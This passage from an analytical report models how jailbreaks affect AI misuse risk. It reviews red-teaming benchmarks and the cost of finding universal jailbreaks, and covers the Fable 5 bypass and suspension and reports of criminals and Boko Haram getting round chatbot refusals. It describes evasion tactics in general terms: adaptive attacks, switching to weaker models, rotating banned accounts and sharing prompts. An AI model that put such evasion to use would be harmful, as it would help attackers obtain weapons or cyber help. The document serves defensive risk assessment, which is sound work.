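The seven-hour expert measurement is compatible with a novice keeping most of the uplift or getting none, depending on how much slower the novice is. In the earlier example, an actor has 60 days and a 10% chance of success with an unguarded assistant, or 2% with none. If a novice needs ten times as long as an expert, the search takes 70 hours, or about nine working days, and three bans at two days each bring the delay to 15 days. That leaves 45 days of useful work and a 7% chance of success, so the novice keeps five of the eight percentage points of uplift. If a novice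 needs 100 times as long, the search alone takes 88 working days and the novice gets no uplift.

The seven-hour figure also doesn't measure how a jailbreak spreads, so the modeller needs separate estimates of how often people publish jailbreaks and how long the jailbreaks keep working.

The time to a first jailbreak also doesn't reflect the chance of getting caught while using it. Suppose that on each day of use, the developer's monitoring has a 5% chance of getting the attacker permanently banned. Someone who needs the model for 30 days has a 21% chance of avoiding a ban for that long, while someone who needs it for one day has a 95% chance. Red-teamers who are exempt from bans would record the same time to a first jailbreak in both cases.

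OpenAI's safeguards also depend on the account. It trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Testers with ordinary accounts would therefore underestimate the obstacles facing an attacker who has been flagged, though their results would be a better guide to what an attacker who has avoided being flagged would face.

### Whether layers fail together

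Both companies argue that several layers of safeguards protect better than any single one. OpenAI combines the model's own refusals with classifiers, detection of misuse after the fact, and action against abusive accounts. Anthropic adds bounties, stronger classifiers that review conversations afterwards, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Even if an attack passes every automated check, the company may learn of it and fix the weakness.

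The benefit of better refusals depends on whether the model and the classifiers miss different attacks. Suppose that OpenAI's classifiers miss 10% of the cyber attacks in its tests. If their misses are unrelated to the model's, 4.1% of attacks get past both layers with GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.85% with Astra, almost a fivefold improvement. If the attacks that beat the classifiers are also the best at beating refusals, the figures are 10% and 8.5%, and the better refusals would have achieved very little.

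Cunningham and colleagues compared the errors of their probe and two ordinary classifiers on about 7,000 recorded attacks. The probe's errors overlapped less with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' errors did with each other. Combining the probe with the larger classifier blocked substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two classifiers helped only modestly. Adding a layer that works differently therefore seems to help more than adding another of the same kind.

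However, the probe and the classifiers were trained on similar data, so they may share blind spots about what counts as dangerous. The recorded attacks don't show whether they do, because the attackers weren't trying to beat that combination. Someone who attacks both layers together will search for inputs that fool both. Bugs in the surrounding software are another common weakness, and Cunningham and colleagues found that they can act as effective jailbreaks however good the classifiers are.

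Account bans, bounties and black-market monitoring rely on different information from classifiers, so they are less likely to fail for the same reasons. But bounties and market monitoring only catch jailbreaks that somebody reports or advertises, and developers can only ban accounts whose misuse they notice. An attacker who finds a jailbreak alone and uses it sparingly may face few obstacles besides the classifiers, which the jailbreak already defeats. Multiplying the failure rates of all the layers would greatly underestimate that attacker's chance of gaining access.

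## Automated tests that compare many models

Expert red-teaming is slow and usually covers one company's system at a time. Attackers can choose between systems, so a modeller also needs to know how well different models resist the same attacks. Automated tests measure this by sending thousands of prepared attacks to several models and using another AI model to grade the answers. The results depend heavily on what the testers count as a success and how many attempts they allow, which is why some tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other.

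### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* tested the flagship models of four companies against 1,500 attacks in June and July 2026. Researchers built the attacks by combining 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. They drew 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

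Trying every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the researchers filtered the attacks in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it if it got at least four of them answered. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again keeping those that got at least half answered. Finally, they tried the attacks that were left on the domain's full set of 72 requests. FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

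| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Experience made a large difference on the two weaker models. For Grok 4.5, a random attack had a 6% chance of being a universal jailbreak, while one chosen by an expert red-teamer had a 77% chance, so someone with that red-teamer's knowledge would usually need only one or two tries.

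FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology on either of the weaker models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested", but no attack on that model reached the 75% mark in biology. Filters probably explain much of the difference between domains. When FAR.AI sent its biology requests without any jailbreak, Google's service blocked at least 97% of them before they reached the model, and xAI's blocked more than 80%. Neither service blocked any cyber requests at that stage. Davies similarly reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that getting past safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

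These results describe particular versions of each model. Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks for biology, all from the expert's set. Grok 4.5 had none for biology, but in every other domain it had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. All four companies have since released newer models, so the July prices may no longer apply.

### How FAR.AI estimates the cost

The $58 and $278 are simple averages. FAR.AI divided what it spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, but has to be confident that it works reliably. FAR.AI therefore made a second estimate, for someone who tests attacks one at a time and stops at the first reliable one. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

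$$\text{cost} = c \times \left[K_1 + s\,(K_2 - K_1)\right] \times \frac{V}{W} \times R$$

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt, which depends on what the developer charges for using the model. The attacker screens each attack on *K*<sub>1</sub> = 8 requests. A share *s* of attacks passes, and the attacker tests those on *K*<sub>2</sub> = 103 requests in total. That is enough requests for an attack that works 85% of the time to have an 80% chance of passing, while one that works 75% of the time has a 5% chance. *V* is the number of attacks in the pool and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker tries *V*/*W* attacks on average. *R* corrects for redundancy, raising the cost when the successful attacks are variants of the same idea.

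Suppose an attempt costs five cents and 10% of attacks pass the screen. Testing one attack then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts on average and costs about 88 cents. If 2% of attacks pass both tests, the attacker tests 50 on average to find one that does, which costs about $44. A redundancy factor of 1.5 raises this to $66.

The redundancy factor is hard to justify as part of a measure of search effort. If 20 attacks in a pool of 1,000 work, someone who draws at random needs about 50 draws to find one, whether or not the 20 are similar. Redundancy matters more after the developer responds, since one fix might block all 20 attacks if they are similar but only one if they are different.

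The second method puts the cost at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and excluding biology. Both methods rank the models in the same order, but they rank the domains differently. Cyber was Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, and the most expensive of the four by the second method, at $206. A modeller can therefore rely more on the ranking of the models than on the price for any one domain.

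If no attack works, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. In that case, FAR.AI sets *W* to about 3, using the same statistical rule used to bound the discovery rate after an unsuccessful bounty. This produces the lower bound of $14,200.

The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) compares that bound with the simple averages. Comparing it with the second method's figures is fairer, because the bound comes from the same method. Finding a jailbreak for the two stronger models then costs at least 69 to 139 times as much as for Grok 4.5, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as for Gemini 3.1 Pro. We can't tell from the bound whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, because FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 for every model and domain where it found nothing, even though the formula includes each model's own price per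 attempt.

### What the lower bound leaves out

FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers, because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale. It says they can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, so someone with $10,000, which is too little for FAR.AI's random search, might still be able to afford a jailbreak. In 2025, the AI Security Institute's experts needed about seven hours to jailbreak a well-defended system, which would cost $3,500 even at $500 an hour.

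The null result also doesn't rule out many undiscovered jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the share of all possible attacks that would work could still be as high as 0.3%. FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them might work.

The estimate is too low for other attackers because it covers only the price of using the model, not the work of building the testing tools or the cost of replacing banned accounts. FAR.AI says the figures show people without its tools which models are harder to jailbreak, but not what a jailbreak would cost them.

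The test also didn't check whether the answers were correct. The grader looked for specific, relevant and harmful content, so the results help estimate the access parameter *a* but not the retention factor *r*. FAR.AI plans to test accuracy in later editions but doubts that this would change the comparison, partly because Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lose little capability when jailbroken.

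A more serious problem is that the grader missed 23.6% of the answers that human reviewers judged to be successful jailbreaks, though it wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. With a 75% threshold, such errors can hide a universal jailbreak. If the errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the threshold.

The grader's miss rate in biology was 33%, so an attack that worked on every request would score only 67% on average. This calculation is too pessimistic, because the grader confirmed the ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. Its misses are probably concentrated in certain kinds of answer. Still, finding no jailbreaks is weaker evidence of security in biology than in cyber, where the miss rate was 11%.

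FAR.AI couldn't measure how often the grader misses successful jailbreaks of well-protected models, because the reviewers found none in the 200 answers they checked from earlier Claude and GPT models. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but it is little evidence of whether the grader would detect a rare success.

### From one attempt to a hundred

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt "breaks" a model, meaning that it gets help with a chemical or biological weapon despite the safeguards. Gray Swan, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, also tests models privately for AI developers, but it says that it pays for the public tests itself and has full editorial control over them (Gray Swan, 2026).

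The table shows the November 2026 results for two models. The last two columns give the chance of at least one break in 10 or 100 attempts, assuming attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model and domain | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
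| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |

The 76% in the first row is 1 − (1 − 0.014)<sup>100</sup>, which assumes that attempts are independent. They are not, so using 76% as the access parameter would be a mistake. Suppose 1.4% of attackers know a method that always works and the others know nothing useful. If everyone makes the same number of attempts, the success rate per attempt is still 1.4%, but after 100 attempts each, only 1.4% of attackers have succeeded.

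Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026 suggests that success is concentrated among a minority of people. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of over 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 would succeed at least once 94% of the time. But only 1,179 people, about a quarter, produced any breaks, averaging 133 each. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, so the contest doesn't prove that persistence is useless.

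FAR.AI's results also suggest that repetition alone achieves little. When FAR.AI sent each of its 360 harmful requests ten times without a jailbreak, Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol answered one, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than someone who repeats the same question. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

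A real attacker also can't count on making 100 attempts. If each failed attempt carries a 5% risk of a permanent ban, the attacker has about a 22% chance of breaking the model before losing the account, even if the attempts are otherwise independent. Opening new accounts would raise that chance again.

Even then, one successful jailbreak may not be enough. At a 1.4% success rate per attempt, a project that needs 30 separate answers would take more than 2,100 attempts on average, unless the attacker finds a reusable method.

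### Why the tests seem to disagree

Tests by Cisco, a networking and security company, make safeguards look much weaker. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2% of single prompts and 11% of conversational attacks succeeded. The rates were 3% and 25% for GPT-5.4, and 18% and 73% for Gemini 3 Pro.

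Conversational attacks did not always work better than single prompts. Against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, 34% of single prompts succeeded but only 8% of conversational attacks did. Settings also mattered, as turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of conversational attacks from 88% to 43%.

These results are poor estimates of how easily people can get help with weapons. The requests included hate speech and profanity, and the researchers chose many prompts because they were likely to succeed. They also tested the models without the filters that companies may add to their products.

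Cisco's July 2026 test is more relevant because it concerned biological weapons. The researchers got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Journal that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

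*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) also gives a success rate of 88% in the headline. This seems to be the figure for Grok 4.1 Fast in the May study, which covered all kinds of harm, so it shouldn't go into an estimate for biological weapons.

The tests ask different questions, as the table shows.

| Test | What counts as a success | Attempts allowed | Result for some of the best-protected models |
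|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | One attack that works on at least 75% of a domain's requests | 1,500 prepared attacks | None found |
| Gray Swan | One break | One | 1.4% chemical, 2.9% biological |
| Conley and Chang | One harmful answer of any kind | A conversation | 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Cisco, July 2026 | A potentially dangerous biological answer | Up to five turns | All three chatbots gave one |

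An attack that works on 60% of requests would almost certainly fail FAR.AI's test, but it would still give an attacker a lot of answers. Two such attacks would cover 84% of requests if their failures were unrelated. A model can therefore have no universal jailbreak and still give a persistent attacker most of what they want. Getting one dangerous answer within five turns also doesn't show that the attacker could get 30 more.

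A modeller should choose the test whose success criterion matches the attack. Universal jailbreaks matter most for a long biological project, while the chance of a single successful jailbreak matters more for a short task. The tests also used different model versions, which could explain some of the disagreement between their results.

### Switching to a weaker model

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that overall security depends largely on the weakest frontier models attackers can reach, because attackers can switch models. In July 2026, anyone with FAR.AI's tools and a few hundred dollars could probably have found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in every domain except biology. Such a jailbreak undermines the safeguards on Claude and GPT only if the jailbroken model is capable enough for the planned attack.

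Suppose that a strong model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points and a weaker one raises it by four. The strong model has good safeguards, which 5% of attackers get past, while 90% get past the weaker model's. If everyone tries the strong model first and the two chances are independent, the average uplift is

$$0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 4 \approx 3.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

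Cutting access to the strong model from 5% to 1% lowers the average uplift only to 3.7 points, while cutting access to the weaker model from 90% to 5% lowers it to 0.7. But if the attack is too difficult for the weaker model to help, the average uplift is 0.5 points before either cut, and improving the weaker model's safeguards doesn't lower it.

FAR.AI didn't measure how capable the four models were, so its results can't show which of these cases applies. The AI Security Institute found only a weak relationship between safeguards and capability, so poor safeguards don't reliably indicate a less capable model. But a jailbroken new model can outperform an unhindered older one, so an attacker with a difficult task has good reason to keep trying the best model rather than switch to one that is easier to jailbreak.

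For biology, the obvious substitutes may be models that FAR.AI left off its leaderboard. *BioRT Bench* (2026), a hackathon paper, scored answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific, actionable help with biological misuse. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi scored 0.88 and 0.79, compared with 0.15 for Claude and 0.16 for GPT. DeepSeek and Kimi refused fewer than 5% of requests even when the researchers asked directly. These scores measure how detailed and usable an answer looks, which isn't enough to show that it would give a novice uplift.

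FAR.AI used a weakly guarded model, a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to help write the harmful requests and to produce the sample answers behind its grading rubrics. Experts reviewed half of the requests, but the rubrics still reflect what DeepSeek could answer. As a result, the rubrics are more useful for showing that another model gives similar help than for detecting help that only a stronger model could give.

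The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating scheme accounts for substitution, because it compares a jailbreak with "existing tools" that, Tom's Hardware reports, include other AI models. This works for measuring what one more jailbreak adds. But if two equally capable models can both be jailbroken, each jailbreak could score zero because the other exists, even though the public can get the capability from either model. A government estimating total exposure should therefore count the capability as available, whatever each jailbreak scores.

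Substitution also limits how long good safeguards can keep a capability out of reach. Once a poorly protected competitor becomes as capable as the best-protected model, access can rise sharply even if nobody finds a new jailbreak for the best-protected one. A modeller therefore needs to update the estimate both when a capable competitor appears and when the developer changes its own safeguards.

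## Evidence from models in use

After a model goes on sale, customers find weaknesses that testers missed, criminals discuss what works, and researchers interview people who have used chatbots to plan attacks. A modeller can also learn from this evidence, which concerns real users, but it is patchier than test results and often does not show whether access, uplift or neither has changed. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had to withdraw three days after its release.

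### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. The safety of the public release therefore depended on safeguards that stopped ordinary users from using abilities available to the partners.

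According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had already spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak (here, a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities), though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

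On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A few hours later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

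On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June but kept the option of reimposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

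### What the bypass could do

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work, which its safeguards blocked out of caution.

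Anthropic's own tests can't settle the matter, because the company had a great deal at stake. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, gave it some outside support after Anthropic showed her the report, telling Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders normally ask. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), based on interviews with administration officials, describes a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The two descriptions can't both be right if they refer to the same demonstration.

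### The government's reasons

The government published neither its order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted at the time. Reporters who saw Lutnick's letter of 12 June disagreed about what it contained. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions, although he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he acted because officials feared such use by China, Russia or other countries of concern. The reporters may have read the same legal passage, with Bloomberg treating it as a formality and Reuters as an explanation.

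Later official statements also refer to who might obtain the models. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). In July, members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. Kessler replied that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (quoted in S&P Global, 2026).

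Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports an account from David Sacks, a presidential adviser. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details.

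The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users didn't need a jailbreak. This suggests that the government was worried about more than Amazon's technique, though it may have treated the two products as one model. The government had some grounds for a wider concern. Tom's Hardware notes that in April, outsiders gained access to the restricted Mythos model using information from a data breach. It also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't mentioned that suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak.

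### Which term the bypass changed

The bypass raised *a* for the requests it unblocked. Its effect on expected harm depends on how much uplift the answers to those requests provide, which is close to zero if free or weaker tools give the same answers.

Suppose a bypass raises the share of attackers who can use a model for routine vulnerability-finding from 5% to 100%, but this help adds only 0.1 percentage points to their chance of success. The average attacker gains 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.1 points. Suppose a different bypass raises the share who can use the model's most advanced hacking abilities from 1% to 2%, and these add 10 points. The average gain is again 0.1 points. A complete failure of the safeguards on low-risk tasks can therefore help attackers no more, on average, than a barely noticeable failure on dangerous ones.

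Anthropic and the officials Fox Business describes disagree far more about uplift than about access. One official made an argument that helps Anthropic's case, telling Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. If GPT-5.5 falls below that bar and can do everything in Amazon's demonstration, then the capabilities it showed fall below the bar too.

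The technique might still have reached further with more work. SC Media reports that the UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to jailbreak the launch version for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and about two days to do the same for multi-step actions, though it did not complete a long attack. The institute warns that these were interim results and that the times don't measure how robust the safeguards are. Even so, the results fit poorly with Anthropic's view on 30 June that all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 were minor. A modeller in mid-June had good reason to leave the estimate of uplift unchanged, raise *a* a little for the more dangerous tasks, and treat both figures as less certain than before.

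Anthropic's fix was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The service sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead. But Opus 4.8 was among the models that had found the same vulnerabilities, so a person who repeated Amazon's request in July might well have received an equally useful answer. If Anthropic's account of the bypass is correct, the fix cannot have prevented much harm.

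The new classifier hinders legitimate users because it flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a summary of the affair from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users found the returned model more restricted in coding and unwilling to answer basic questions in the biological sciences. The suspension was much less selective, because it cut off all public access to Fable 5 for 19 days, for defenders as well as attackers, while the weaker models that could do the same work stayed on sale.

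### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks in early July to give companies and governments a common measure for such disputes (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no practical concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The Frontier Model Forum's later draft uses the same four measures as Anthropic's.

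The table shows how each measure corresponds to the risk model.

| Measure | What Anthropic asks | Nearest term in the risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Uplift, after any loss of quality (*r*) |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of task does it work? | How much of an attack the help covers, and how fast the evasion cost *E*(*r*) rises |
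| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Access (*a*) for those who already know the technique |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Access (*a*) for everyone else |

Capability gain combines two quantities that a modeller would estimate separately. Anthropic lowers the score if a jailbroken model produces many answers and only an expert can tell which work, because the attacker must still supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. This lower score reflects the same effect as the jailbreak tax.

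An assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The risk equation multiplies its terms, but adding scores is equivalent if each point stands for a fixed multiple, as with logarithms. The draft makes one exception to adding: a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores, just as multiplying by zero gives zero. A zero for discoverability doesn't have this effect, which is sensible because a secret technique can leak.

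Assessors may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if the developer can't fix the weakness soon, if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others, or if it has already revealed a serious flaw in widely used software. That last case matters because a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if the vulnerability affects millions of computers.

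The scale leaves out the number of attackers and the chance that the developer catches them, so it can rank jailbreaks but can't estimate expected harm. It also gives the top score for capability gain only to help that matches or greatly speeds up experts. A jailbreak that made thousands of amateurs moderately competent would score lower but could do more damage.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. It imagines an attacker who jailbreaks a model to find this flaw when no other tool can. The capability gain and the severity are both large. If someone uses the same jailbreak to find the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

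In the risk equation, *p*(without) now equals *p*(with). Suppose that in 2021 an attacker had a 20% chance of breaking into a company with knowledge of the flaw and a 2% chance without it, an uplift of 18 percentage points. Today, after years of repairs, the chance might be 3% with or without the model's help. A severity rating therefore needs a date, because a jailbreak that deserves a high rating in June may deserve a low one by December if several other companies have released equally capable models.

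Anthropic draws the boundary of its classifiers in a similar way. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and treats those they can find as a much lower risk. By this standard, Amazon's bypass is a CJS-0 finding if Anthropic's tests are right and a severe one if the officials are right. The comparison used in the scale would settle the dispute, but someone still has to run it. Anthropic designed the scale just after arguing that its own case involved no capability gain, which is a good reason for someone else to do the scoring.

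### Criminals who use AI

Some of the most direct evidence about real attackers comes from reports in which AI developers describe misuse they have found on their own services. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude Code, its programming tool, in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. At least one attacker therefore got substantial help from a commercial model with safeguards.

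The campaign does not seem to have been typical. CoinGeek reports that a University of Cambridge team looked for the same pattern in discussions on cybercrime forums and didn't find it. Forum members who used AI coding assistants were mostly people who could already program, and they used them much as ordinary developers do. The study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), also tracked discussion of "Dark AI" services, which sellers advertise as chatbots without safeguards. That discussion has declined since early 2024 and has largely been replaced by discussion of jailbreaking mainstream models. Even people who claimed to be developing a Dark AI service admitted that a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak would work at least as well.

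This is evidence that criminals see jailbreaking as a practical way to get help, and it supports treating mainstream models as the main source of access. It is weaker evidence about uplift, because forum members may understate or exaggerate how much a tool helps them, and skilled criminals have good reason not to discuss their methods where researchers can read them.

### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

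The most detailed evidence about an armed group comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* in 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. They said both of the group's main factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for help with weapons, explosives, tactics and reviews of past attacks.

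The chatbots sometimes refused, but former members described the refusals as manageable because trained users knew ways around them, could ask outside trainers for help and switched accounts when a company blocked one. Foreign jihadists had taught selected commanders in person between 2023 and 2025, once in a session for about 30 to 50 people. Each faction set up a unit to manage the paid subscriptions and accounts. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they sent their questions to the unit, which sent back answers.

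Under this arrangement, the modeller should estimate the access parameter, *a*, for the organisation as a whole and count the organisation's attacks rather than its fighters. If 20 trained operators each have an independent 10% chance of getting an answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%, and the whole faction can use the result. The true figure is probably lower, because operators who learned the same tricks from the same trainer are not independent. But a test of what one novice can do alone will still underestimate a group like this, whose members may know little about AI but have money, instruction and spare accounts.

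The interviews provide little basis for quantifying uplift, and users' enthusiasm for a tool is poor evidence that it works. HSToday notes that Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities and does not claim that AI enabled attacks that were otherwise impossible. Former members described more powerful explosives and better use of small units, but they also described a failure. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, one faction used AI to learn how to jump trenches on motorcycles, and 18 fighters died in training while eight made the jump.

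Some requests were for general information that needed no jailbreak, so the number of answers the group received overstates how often it got past safeguards. Because only a few people could use the tools, some interviewees may have been repeating what others told them.

The evidence is also ageing. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. Either way, much of what former members described involved models and safeguards that companies have since replaced, and Juelich did not test whether the same methods still work. Her findings justify a high value of *a* for organised groups using the commercial chatbots of that period, but not for Fable 5, or for help with biological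 weapons, where safeguards are usually stronger. Juelich says the group's use of AI "remains conventional", although some former members said it had considered mass-casualty weapons.

The German broadcaster DW reports that two researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, found extremists on Telegram also exchanging prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. In terms of Anthropic's scale, exchanging prompts makes techniques easier to discover. Sharing subscriptions also weakens account bans, since a banned user can borrow somebody else's account.

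Small Wars Journal also describes a finding by analysts Broekaert and Webber that documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly in 2025. Some of this rise would have happened even if the tools were useless to terrorists, because far more people of every kind were using chatbots by then. To estimate uplift, a researcher would need to compare plots that used AI with similar plots that didn't, and see which got further.

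### What detection hides

Developers can report only the misuse they notice, and they are most likely to notice attackers who trigger the safeguards. Suppose that 100 attackers try to misuse a model and 20 succeed. The developer detects 60% of those who fail, because their blocked requests appear in its logs, but only 10% of those who succeed. It therefore detects 48 failures and two successes, and might conclude that 4% of attackers succeed when the true figure is 20%.

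Better monitoring reduces this bias. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks it missed at first. But no company can see what its former users do on a competitor's service or with a model on their own computers.

A report of no successful misuse therefore means little without an estimate of how much misuse the developer would catch. If the developer catches one successful attacker in ten and has found none, the expected number of successful attackers could still be as high as 30, by the same rule that gives 3/*H* for an unsuccessful bounty. If the developer catches nine in ten, the limit is about three. Developers seldom know their detection rate, but they could estimate it by having testers misuse the service without warning the monitoring team.

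Interviews and press reports tend to err in the opposite direction and overstate use. A researcher who studies a group because it uses AI will find a lot of use, and a journalist has little reason to write about a criminal who gave up after a model refused to help. Averaging the two kinds of evidence won't cancel their biases, because nobody knows how large either bias is.

### Claims that nobody has verified

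Public claims about jailbreaks are an even poorer guide to access. On 8 June 2026, a Telegram user claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all major models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), by ZeroFox, a company that monitors criminal markets, records the claim but no demonstration or price. ZeroFox found no jailbreaks for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 offered on Telegram.

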